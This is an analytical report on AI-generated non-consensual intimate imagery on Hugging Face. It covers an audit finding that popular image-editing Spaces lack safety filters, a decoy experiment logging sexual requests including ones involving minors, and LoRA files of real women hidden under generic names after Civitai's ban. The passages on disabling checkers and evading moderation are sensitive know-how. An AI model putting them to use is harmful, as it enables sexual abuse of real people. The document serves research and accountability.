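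Image editing was very likely one of the 14 tasks. If so, it contributed at most 100 of the nearly 500 Spaces, although some Spaces in other groups, such as those that turn photographs into videos, could also produce NCII. The overall 3% doesn't show how the moderated Spaces were distributed across tasks. In the most favourable case, all of the roughly 15 moderated Spaces were among 100 image editors, and 85% of the editors had no filter. If the moderated Spaces were all text-to-image, which would fit their reliance on a filter made for Stable Diffusion, none of the image editors had one. In both cases, most popular image editors lacked a filter in their code, provided that GLM-5.2 read most of the code correctly.

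The model behind a Space also affects the risk. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, sexual AI videos online come disproportionately from a small number of models. An unfiltered Space that runs one of these models is a much bigger concern than one whose model draws bodies badly. Multiplying the 97% by the seven in nine editing models that undressed a woman would not give the share of Spaces that are both unfiltered and able to undress someone, because the 97% covers many kinds of Space and the seven in nine covers only top-ranked editors.

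### Why authors leave filters out

Many authors probably left out a filter without deciding to, because they copied example code that had none. Someone who wants to demonstrate a new model copies the example from its documentation, adds a box for the picture and a box for the text, and publishes the result as a Space.

Nearly all of the most popular image and video Spaces were online without a filter, so Hugging Face evidently doesn't require one for publication. Authors don't have to build anything that enforces its content rules. Hassan asked the company what review and approval process an image-editing Space went through before it became public.

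Apple and Google review phone apps before listing them. Daffalla and colleagues found that 30% of the face-swap apps they tested blocked at least one nude swap, ten times the share of Spaces with output moderation. The comparison is rough and somewhat favors the apps, because they tested how the apps behaved and so could detect safeguards on remote servers, which an audit of code can miss. Many app developers also run a business and have more to lose than a hobbyist with a free Space.

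A hosting company can also provide a default safeguard itself. Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, turns on a safety checker for everyone who uses certain image models, or any version adapted from them, through its website. People who upload an adapted model don't have to add a checker. But Replicate's *Safety checking* acknowledges that the checker is sometimes too restrictive, and customers who run the models from their own programs can disable it.

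False alarms cause problems for Space authors. According to a comment in the safety checker's code, quoted by Boykis (2022), a higher value of the adjustment $a$ makes the filter stronger "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". Boykis concludes that content safety still depends heavily on human judgment, since somebody has to choose the value. A Space author who chooses a strict one will get complaints from users whose holiday photographs were blocked. An author who chooses a lax one will get few complaints from the women in undressed pictures, because they usually never learn which Space was used.

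An effective filter could also drive away much of a Space's audience. If other image-editing Spaces attract as many sexual requests as the AI Forensics decoys did, an author who blocks those requests would turn away most visitors and lose any likes they might have left.

Computing costs are a weaker excuse, because the checker runs CLIP once on the finished picture, while the image model may run a far larger network dozens of times to make it. A Space's author still has to find, connect and test a suitable filter, which takes some effort for a demo that earns nothing.

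Some Space authors may regard safety as the model developer's job. Rando and colleagues give that view some support by arguing that removing sensitive pictures from the training data is probably much more effective than any output filter. A Space author can't do that. But most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested still needed a filter, whatever their developers had done in training.

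## What users asked the decoy Spaces to do

Bouchaud and Semenzin used their decoy Spaces to measure demand for sexual images, since the missing filters matter more if many visitors want them. They gave the decoys neutral branding that didn't suggest nudity, so each looked like any other image editor until the error message appeared. A notice asked visitors not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to.

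In one week the decoys received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. To spare the research team from sorting them, Bouchaud and Semenzin used Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that can interpret pictures and text together. They checked a subset of the results by hand but don't give an error rate. They also don't say how many decoys they ran or how visitors found them.

### From 1,081 requests to 622

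The published percentages have different denominators. The table converts them into approximate numbers of requests.

| Requests | Published share | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 | 58% |
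| Sexual and concerning a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

The 61% figure comes closest to measuring demand for NCII, though most headlines used the 73% figure. The difference is about 134 sexual requests that didn't sexualise anyone in an uploaded picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't describe these as a group. Some may have been for images of invented people, or for changes to pictures that were already pornographic. The non-sexual requests were for ordinary edits such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph.

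The 655 don't include all the requests about minors, because the 6.7% is a share of all sexual requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin publish two examples of requests about minors. One came with a picture of a clothed girl, while the other describes a child and gives her age, but they mention no picture. A working tool might have produced CSAM from either request, but only the first clearly involved a picture of a particular child.

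### The number of requests about children

In a technical note published a week after the report, Bouchaud and Faddoul of AI Forensics give a lower figure, writing that the queries targeted children "in up to 4.5% of cases". If that means 4.5% of all 1,081 requests, it comes to 49, about four fewer than the July percentages imply. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the July percentages give at least 4.8% however they were rounded. If "cases" means only the 789 sexual queries, 4.5% is about 36, and the gap is much larger.

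The note doesn't mention the change. AI Forensics updated its project page on 5 August to announce the note, but the page still gives 6.7%. One guess is that the researchers rechecked some doubtful ages and reclassified a few requests, which would fit the words "up to". Other guesses are that they left out requests without a picture, or that they used the total before removing duplicates. That total was about 1,180 submissions, of which 53 would be 4.5%.

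The difficulty of judging age matters much more than four requests. Gemma 4 often had to decide from a single picture whether someone was under 18, and many of the people in such pictures are probably close to that age. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier analysis of 20,000 images made by Grok, the xAI chatbot that people can use publicly on X, reported a median apparent age of 22.5 for the women in them. If the decoy pictures were similar, a misjudgement of a few years would often have led Gemma 4 to classify an adult as a minor or a minor as an adult.

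Even a low error rate can distort the count for a small category. The formula used to correct the count of filters in the code audit can also correct the count of 53 requests about minors. If Gemma 4 recognised 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 1% of the adults, the real number would be 51. If it wrongly flagged 2%, the number would be 42, and at 5% only 16. With the same 90% recognition and no false alarms, it would be 59, because the only errors would be missed minors. The 73% share of sexual requests is much less sensitive to such errors. If the model recognised 90% of the sexual requests and wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary ones, the real share would be 80%.

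*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, looked for sexualised pictures of real people made on request in 50,041 public conversations where Grok had made an image. A language model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, about 3% of the total. The model missed very few real cases in a validation sample, but 42% of its flags were wrong because real cases were so rare.

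Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say whether their manual check of the decoy data covered the 53 requests flagged as involving minors, though reading them all would have taken little time. WIRED describes the people in these requests more carefully, as "apparent children". Bouchaud did a similar check on the Grok images. A model judged that 2% of the 20,000 images showed someone aged 18 or younger, and he went through that subset himself. He found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, such as a bikini.

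### Requests that went beyond nudity

Bouchaud and Semenzin print a page of requests showing that many users wanted more than undressing. Some wanted the pictured woman to appear in a sex act, often with a man added to the scene. Others asked for sex toys, bodily fluids, exposed poses or changes to her body. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that users also asked for clothed women in sexualised poses, so the 83% covers more than nudity. AI Forensics doesn't say how common each type of request was.

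Semenzin told WIRED that the abuse could also involve removing a Muslim woman's hijab. The one published request that mentions a hijab asks for the women to be naked with the head covering still on. Other requests may have asked for its removal, but the report gives no number. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief published in January, before the experiment, argues for a broad definition that counts the removal of a hijab as harm even though the resulting picture isn't sexually explicit.

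In Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok, 60% of the 1,526 confirmed conversations involved making clothes more revealing, 54% a change to a sexualised outfit, and 42% removing clothes or increasing nudity. A fifth involved a new pose or camera angle. Most conversations fell into at least two of these categories. The study includes only requests that Grok fulfilled, after X had already restricted such edits. People using a tool that appears to have no restrictions probably ask for explicit nudity more often.

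### The people in the pictures

Few of the people were famous. Bouchaud and Semenzin put recognisable individuals at 3.6% of requests to the decoys, and Bouchaud and Faddoul write that 96% of the "NCII requests" involved people who weren't public figures. The two figures are broadly consistent, though they seem to have different denominators.

However, Gemma 4 may have missed minor public figures, because it would probably recognise a film star but not a town councillor or someone with a modest online following. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post a photograph and ask others to make a sexual image from it. They used a wider definition of celebrity that included influencers with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Of 16,876 requests over 41 days in early 2026, 75% concerned people who weren't celebrities.

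Cui and colleagues conclude that users mostly target people in their own social circles. Their count doesn't establish this, since a person who isn't a celebrity may be a stranger whose photograph the user found online. Some image makers on the board asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, so some requests presumably concerned acquaintances. Some makers also refused to make images of celebrities, which may have raised the share of ordinary people in the count.

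In the Grok study, by contrast, only 23% of the targets were private individuals, while 25% were content creators and 24% were celebrities. Grok's users often reply to public posts, which gives them easy access to pictures of people with an audience. An image editor on Hugging Face suits someone who already has a photograph of an ordinary person, whereas someone who wants images of a celebrity can look for an add-on file trained on that celebrity's likeness. The Grok study's classification is unreliable, though, because the model used for it assigned the right public role in only 52% of a checked sample.

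Bouchaud and Semenzin say it is unclear how many of the ordinary people were real rather than AI-generated. Yet in their discussion of ethics they write that the users were very likely trying to make non-consensual content "of a real person". They don't have the evidence to say the people were real. If half of the 655 pictures showed invented people, about 330 requests, or 30% of the total, could have produced NCII.

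Some users may also have uploaded pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner. Fontana and colleagues examined the wording of the 1,526 Grok requests and found that 57 (4%) presented the user as the person in the picture. Wording is weak evidence of consent, but the low share suggests that self-portraits are a small part of the demand.

### Whether 73% is a lower bound

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound on the share of explicit content that such Spaces handle, because they didn't market their decoys as sexual. This is reasonable for Spaces that openly advertise undressing, which surely get a higher share. The argument is weaker for ordinary image editors, because several features of the experiment may have raised the figure.

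One is the error message. A person who wants to remove a background may give up after one failure and use another tool. A person who wants a nude picture may suspect a filter and try different wording. Removing duplicates doesn't catch this, because each new wording counts as a new request. If people with sexual requests sent $r$ times as many different requests as other visitors, and $q$ is the sexual share of requests, their share of the visitors is

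$$p = \frac{q}{q + r(1-q)}$$

With $q = 0.73$, if visitors who wanted something sexual each made twice as many requests as other visitors, they would be 57% of all visitors. If they made three times as many, they would be 47%. Working tools also encourage repeated use, since someone who gets one picture may want more. The share of sexual requests in a working Space could therefore be higher or lower than in the decoys.

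Removing duplicates may have raised the sexual share of requests. Many people type the same few words to remove a background, while sexual requests tend to be longer and more varied. If the researchers compared only the text, they may have merged ordinary requests from different visitors. Comparing text and picture together would have avoided this, but they don't say which method they used. For the sexual share to have been as low as half before duplicates were removed, they would need to have removed almost 500 ordinary duplicates and no sexual ones, which seems unlikely in an experiment of this size.

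The number of people who sent the requests is also unknown, because AI Forensics kept no record of accounts, addresses or device identifiers. The requests were in 33 languages, so they probably came from more than a handful of people, but a few could still have sent a large part of them. Fontana and colleagues, who could count users, found that 839 people were behind the 1,526 Grok cases and that the nine most active were responsible for 20% of them.

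If 1,081 different people had each sent one request to the decoys, the 73% would have a margin of error of less than three percentage points. If the requests were as concentrated among users as those to Grok, and each person always wanted the same kind of edit, the margin would be more than six points, which still leaves a clear majority. The figure for minors is less certain. If one user sent 20 of the 53 requests, leaving that person out would lower the share from 6.7% to 4.3%. A count of the different faces in the uploaded pictures would have helped show how concentrated the requests were without identifying any users.

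The visitors may also have differed from most people who edit images with AI. People whose requests ChatGPT or Gemini refuses have more reason to try Hugging Face than people who want a new background. Users have already moved thousands of models there after another site banned the models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If refused users do go to Hugging Face, the 73% may be accurate for its unfiltered editors but far too high for image editing in general.

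Other features of the design probably lowered the share. The notice about personal information and rights may have put some people off, and Gemma 4 may have missed sexual requests that were worded indirectly. A new Space with no likes may also attract different visitors from a popular one, although it is hard to say whether that would raise or lower the share.

The 73% is therefore a fair estimate of the share of requests that are sexual for an unknown, neutrally named editor on Hugging Face. The share could be lower for popular editors, but even if it were half as large, more than a third of their requests would be sexual.

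### Other measurements of real use

The share of images that are sexual varies between services. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud found that 53% of the images Grok made between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 showed people in minimal attire. The New York Times estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that the share of pictures rated unsafe for work on Civitai, a site for sharing image models and pictures made with them, rose from 41% to 80% in two years.

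| Measurement | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026 | Sexual requests to the decoy Spaces | 73% |
| Bouchaud, December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times, nine days | Grok images sexualising women | at least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues, February to March 2026 | Grok image conversations that produced a sexualised picture of a real person on request | 3% |
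| *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, end of 2024 | Civitai images rated unsafe for work | 80% |

The figures differ partly because of how the categories are defined. A bikini counts as minimal attire even if the person was already wearing one in the original photo, and much of what Civitai rates as unsafe may show invented characters. The 3% is a share of completed images, so it excludes requests that Grok refused, while the decoys recorded requests whether or not a real tool would have fulfilled them.

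Restrictions probably explain more. In its January brief, AI Forensics reports that the share of Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X began tightening access. X also limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and a change in Grok's users may have contributed, so the drop doesn't show that fewer people wanted such pictures.

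Children made up a much smaller share of the Grok images than of the decoy requests, at 0.8% compared with 6.7%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Grok may have refused more of the requests about children, and its users were posting in public, where they had more reason to be careful. The organisations also used different methods to judge age, which may explain part of the difference.

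Leaked databases show how people use working tools when they think nobody is watching. *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, 2025) describes an unprotected database of 1,099,985 files from an image generator. Nearly everything in the limited sample Fowler viewed was pornographic. Some images appeared to show minors, and others looked like unaltered photographs of real people that users may have uploaded as source material. The Daily Dot reports on an earlier leak Fowler discovered, of 93,485 images from a South Korean company's "nudify" app. Nearly all the files he viewed from that leak were explicit.

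These leaks support the claim that users of such tools upload photographs of people who appear to be real, but they can't confirm the 73%. Fowler didn't draw a random sample, and both services attracted people who wanted sexual images, the first by offering "unrestricted" and adult pictures.

### The ethics of the decoys

The decoys deceived visitors, who thought they were using a working editor and didn't know that researchers would read their requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin defend this by saying that they collected only what users submitted, produced no images, and did nothing to encourage harmful requests. Asking for consent would have defeated the purpose, because few people would request a nude picture of a classmate if they knew researchers were recording them.

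The claim that the decoys didn't encourage misuse is mostly convincing. They offered the same thing as thousands of other Spaces, and nobody had to type anything sexual. The error messages may have prompted some users to try again, but those users had already chosen what to ask for.

Bouchaud and Semenzin write that no user is identifiable from the data, but this may be wrong for anyone who uploaded a picture of themselves or typed a name. Users also uploaded photographs of other people without asking them, and the research group recorded those too. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say how long they keep the pictures or who can see them, and they mention no ethics board review. Fontana and colleagues, who collected only public posts, did get approval from their university's ethics board.

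Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that their report could help people find unfiltered tools, but argue that users were already finding them and that not publishing would do more harm. They put a warning before the page of explicit requests and say the examples are needed to show how degrading the abuse is. A general description would have conveyed most of this, though it might have had less effect on legislators.

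The minimal logging also protected the people who asked for sexual images of children. In January, AI Forensics had passed Grok material showing suspected minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of child abuse images. It could pass on the requests made to the decoys too, but it had no account names or internet addresses to go with them. Logging those details would have allowed it to report individual users, but would also have meant collecting them from everyone who only wanted to restore an old photograph.

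## Add-on files that depict named people

Most of the sexual requests to the decoy Spaces included a photograph of the person to be depicted. Hugging Face also hosts files that make the photograph unnecessary. Someone trains a small file on pictures of one person, usually a well-known woman, and uploads it. Other people can download it, combine it with an image model on their own computers and generate new pictures of her from a written description. Most of these files are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations).

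### What is in the file

An image model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Ordinary retraining changes every number in $W$ and produces a file as big as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving $W$ as it is and training a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product $BA$ is the same size as $W$, but $B$ and $A$ together contain far fewer numbers if $r$, the rank, is small. A full correction to a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix takes 9 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together take $16 \times (3{,}000 + 3{,}000) = 96{,}000$, about 1% as many.

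The file is small because it contains only $B$ and $A$. When Hu and colleagues applied the method to one language model, it cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training also takes little computation because the computer adjusts only the small matrices. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting platform and found that 16 was the most common rank.

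So small a correction can be enough because the model can already draw people, and the file only has to add what is particular to one of them. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, and the layer computes

$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The number $a \cdot x$ measures how well the input matches a pattern, which might correspond to a name in the user's request. The column $b$ is the resulting change, such as a shift towards a certain face. A typical LoRA has about 16 of these pairs in each of many layers.

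The user does not need a photograph because whoever trained the file already collected them, and the likeness is now stored in $B$ and $A$. A filter that inspects uploaded pictures therefore has nothing to inspect.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that LoRAs also have many harmless uses. The same technique can teach a model a drawing style, or the face of someone who has consented.

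### How many there were before Civitai's ban

The most detailed count comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. They found 34,439 models on the model-sharing site Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths of these models were LoRAs, and one user had uploaded 975 of the 34,439. The researchers relied on the models' metadata (names, tags, descriptions and download counts) and, for ethical reasons, generated no images.

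The tag was applied loosely. Over a thousand of the models also had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders said they had trained their files on as few as 20 pictures, and many people with a public profile have that many online. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of image models advertised for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, found 16 models that depicted particular content creators and, according to their descriptions, were trained on pictures from those people's social media.

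A classmate with a private account is harder to depict this way, though an image editor needs only one photograph. The images on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied are consistent with this difference. One image model for which people have made many celebrity LoRAs accounted for 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities, but 18% of those of other people.

The widely quoted figure that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a second, smaller study by Hawkins and colleagues, not from the 34,439 models. They read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular families of image model on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged that about 2,080 depicted an identifiable person. Of those, 96% depicted women. The larger set was probably just as lopsided, since 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted women.

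| Variants in the second study | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 10,191 | 5,158 |
| Depicting an identifiable person | 1,884 | 197 |
| Share of those examined | 18% | 4% |
| Downloads of those depicting a person | 1.48 million in total | 78,000 a month |

At the end of 2024, Civitai hosted the overwhelming majority of these files. Downloads are harder to compare because Hugging Face supplied only monthly figures, which Hawkins and colleagues warn may understate its role. At 78,000 downloads a month, the 197 files on Hugging Face would match Civitai's total downloads in about 19 months, so Hugging Face may have been a more important source than its file count suggests.

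These figures don't measure how many sexual images were made, or how many models were intended for making them. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the 34,439 models as "sexy" and well under 1% as "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a good reason to leave such tags off. The real share of models intended for NCII is probably much higher than the tags indicate, but nobody can determine it from metadata.

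### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai depended on card payments because users bought an on-site currency to generate images. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it stopped people from earning money with real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The processors weren't satisfied, and the following month 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking credit cards on May 23.

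The day before that deadline, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model and image based on a real person, famous or not, even if the content was innocent. It said it had to make the change to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the US and Europe. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, at least for a while.

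Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and its users were already organising to save them. Hundreds of people joined a channel on the chat service Discord where they shared the banned models and copied them to Hugging Face. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the copies in July 2025. They had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. People found them through a separate website that showed what each file depicted, gave sample pictures and linked to the copy.

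404 Media traced the copies with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had studied Civitai. They supplied a list of the deleted models, which numbered at least 50,000, and the reporter looked them up on the archive website. About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The vast majority of the copies depicted female celebrities. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well have wanted those for satire.

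Other hosts were also under pressure that month. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a second model-sharing site had "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models. The restrictions probably made Hugging Face more attractive to uploaders.

A week after 404 Media's article on the copies, the news outlet Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that the site hosted dozens of models of female celebrities with explicit file names. One was for making sexual images of an actress, whose likeness looked teenage, and had been online for almost five months. When Transformer ran the model's preview pictures through a reverse image search, many of the results showed the actress as a child. The description of another file, for making videos of her, referred to a film released when she was 15.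 That file's name wasn't explicit, but it was in a folder with many pornographic models.

Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all these files, and by 24 July the company had removed some of them. The video model was still there, and the most prolific uploaders still had their accounts. A brief further search turned up many more such models from the same users.

Transformer looked again in June 2026, and its *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that a single user was hosting more than a dozen LoRAs explicitly intended for nude deepfakes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Many of those depicted were women close to the Republican Party. The file names showed that the LoRAs were meant for an image model used mainly for pornography, and none of the files had an age restriction.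 The LoRAs help a model to draw a new picture, so despite the headline they aren't nudification tools in the sense of software that undresses an uploaded photograph.

Since 2025, Hugging Face had removed the model of the teenage-looking actress and some or all of the other content from the earlier uploaders, but most of those uploaders apparently still had accounts.

Benjamin Shultz, lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, told WIRED in July 2026 that the platform still had dozens of models for making images of named real people. The sample pictures tended to be suggestive, with bare shoulders or a skimpy top, but not nude. Shultz suspects that uploaders have learned what might alert moderators, so the sexual purpose is now "more implied than overt".

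Shultz's "dozens" described files that name the person. The copies from Civitai had names that concealed the person's identity, so his figure is not evidence of a steep fall from 404 Media's 5,000. It is unclear how many of those copies remain.

### Why the files are hard to moderate

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, so a moderator can easily decide what to do about a file with an explicit name, but can't judge a file from a name like "LORA". Even a full description of the training may not be enough, because a file trained only on ordinary portraits can still produce sexual images when someone combines it with a pornographic model. Sources also disagree about what the rules cover. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people, while Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against publishing content without the consent of the people represented and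 conclude that all such models probably broke it.

Keyword searches miss many prohibited or restricted image models. Wang and colleagues found 621 of them by searching Hugging Face with keywords. By following links from an outside archive, they found 3,820 files in Hugging Face repositories, 80% of which had no description or an empty one. The comparison is rough because one model can have several files. Most of the models in the study were for sexual content in general, and only 935 of the 23,947 they collected across eight sites were classed as depicting real people. But the uploaders hid files using the same method 404 Media described.

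Models often remain available after one site removes them. Of the models listed in the archive, 12% had already been banned from Civitai but were still available. Among the models that people on 4chan recommended to one another, Cui and colleagues counted 864 sexual LoRAs of particular people, 98.6% of them female celebrities. Nearly all the sexual models shared on the board came through one archive, and 63% of those had been deleted from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

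The Zurich researchers' list included each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that is the same for every exact copy, whatever the file's name. With such a list, a host could find exact copies and block new uploads of them, though altering a file would change its hash. The 3,820 files came from only 424 accounts, so closing accounts might accomplish more than deleting files one at a time, at least until the uploaders opened new accounts.

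Cui and colleagues argue that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. If a file's name is uninformative, the host has to examine the file itself. Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, developed a way to examine files without generating any images, because a test image from a file made for CSAM could itself be illegal. In certain layers, their program finds the direction in which the correction $BA$ changes the layer's output most strongly, which corresponds to $b$ in the rank-1 example. A simple classifier then learns which directions go with which subjects.

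The researchers tested the method only on harmless LoRAs that they had trained themselves. On 300 LoRAs trained on faces, it separated children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is promising for detecting CSAM, although a real file might combine subjects in ways that the harmless ones didn't. The method would help less with NCII involving adults, because it might show that a file draws a woman's face but not whether she agreed.

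Hugging Face has little influence over a LoRA once someone has downloaded it. Unlike a visitor to a Space, a person who runs a LoRA at home doesn't send requests to Hugging Face, and deleting the file from the site doesn't remove that person's copy. But some people use commercial services that run the models for them, and those services could filter the results. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 listings for prohibited or restricted models at two such services.

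### Pages that rate undressing services

Hugging Face also hosts text that can lead people to tools elsewhere. Bouchaud and Semenzin found pages where users scored competing undressing services on "identity retention", meaning how well the result preserved the person's face, and on "anatomical correctness".

Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say how many pages recommended undressing services or how many people read them, so the pages' contribution to NCII is unknown. These pages should be much easier to moderate than the LoRAs, because they have to mention the services and an ordinary text search can find them. WIRED also found pages promoting such services. Some disappeared after it contacted Hugging Face, but it couldn't tell whether its enquiry was the reason.

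## How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face already had rules against NCII when AI Forensics published its findings. *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the relevant part of the content policy. The policy restricts sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" and "underage nudity or any sexual Content involving minors". The company can remove or block access to content and suspend or close accounts.

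These rules apply more clearly to pictures than to the tools that make them. A nude picture of a real woman who never agreed to it is plainly sexual content created without consent, but a general image editor isn't sexual content, even if it would make that picture for anyone who asked. The clause also doesn't require a Space's creator to add a filter. Bouchaud and Semenzin read the policy as a ban on generating such images on the platform. On that reading, a visitor who requests one breaks the rules, but the creator of an unfiltered Space may not be breaking them.

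Another clause does cover what other people might do with an upload. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, before uploading content, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The clause doesn't mention NCII of adults. But for someone uploading an image editor, an obvious step would be to add a filter that blocks all nudity, which would also protect adults.

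That duty seems to have come from Australia. In November 2025, the country's online safety regulator said Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to make sexual images of children, including real children and survivors of abuse (eSafety, 2025). It said Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. The company must enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*. It is unclear whether the duty covers users outside Australia. eSafety says it binds all account holders, but ConductAtlas lists the clause under a heading about Australian users.

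### Reporting a Space or a file

Anyone can report a model or a Space through a menu on its page by choosing a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other") and writing a description. The site then opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead.

Hugging Face prefers to handle disputes in the open. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says the company wants users and repository authors to settle conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". That approach is sensible for a broken demo or a licence dispute.

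This arrangement is bad for a woman who discovers a LoRA of herself, because she would have to write that the file depicts her on a page that the uploader and everyone else can read. If the file has a name like "Test model", her complaint may be the first thing on the page that identifies her. She can instead email the company privately at a safety address that its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, gave to Transformer in July 2025, but the reporting instructions in the documentation don't mention that address.

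Reports from victims can't do much about image editors, because the woman in the picture rarely knows which Space produced it, and the people who do know are mostly the ones who wanted the picture.

Staff have milder options than deletion. Hugging Face says that when users flag a model as high risk, it considers showing the model less prominently in feeds and the trending list, asking the author to make it private, or gating access to it. These options could be useful for a general image editor with no filter, since most of its uses are harmless and deletion would block those too.

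### From advance notice to a "gap"

Bouchaud and Semenzin gave Hugging Face advance notice so that it could act before they published. They don't say how long it had or which of its comments they used. Those comments may have prompted the passage where they "would also like to clarify" that they aren't accusing Hugging Face of being the source of the tools or the images, but this is a guess.

Hugging Face did not at first answer WIRED's questions, but some of the pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine contacted the company. It had made a statement by 30 July, when the Joint Economic Committee published a letter in which Senator Hassan described the statement, citing WIRED. According to Hassan, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts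 or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible. Hassan quoted only the word "gap" directly, so the original statement may have been more carefully qualified.

"Some developers" is generous, given how few filters the code audit found. The wording also implies that filters are the developers' choice and the shortage is their fault, although Hugging Face could have required a filter in every published Space.

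On 5 August, Bouchaud and Semenzin announced an automated test of Spaces, which suggests that measures other than checking what users type and what they get back were available. The test doesn't refute the company's statement, which was about those two checks.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities within two days.

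### Hassan's questions

Hassan wrote as the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Joint Economic Committee. In her letter, which was not a subpoena, she asked Delangue to answer by 20 August.

She first asks about the period before the findings came out: how the company made sure that Spaces followed its policies, how it identified and responded to prompts that broke them, and whether it had any further safeguards against NCII or sexual content involving minors. The company's public documents suggest part of the answer. Its rules make uploaders responsible for reducing risk, and its reporting system relies on someone noticing a problem.

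Her questions about what happened next are harder to answer with generalities. She asks for a description of the work on the "gap" and a timeline. She also asks how many Spaces or other tools Hugging Face has identified as capable of generating NCII, and how many it has removed or otherwise acted against. If the company had identified many but acted against few, that would mean it knew about the tools and left them up. If it had identified almost none, it probably hadn't looked, given that AI Forensics found seven capable models among nine.

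Hassan responds to the technical objection by asking whether Hugging Face has ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what specifically prevented it from doing so. A company that had tried and failed would have test results, error rates or cost estimates to show. She also asks whether Hugging Face maintains any filters based on machine learning or fixed rules.

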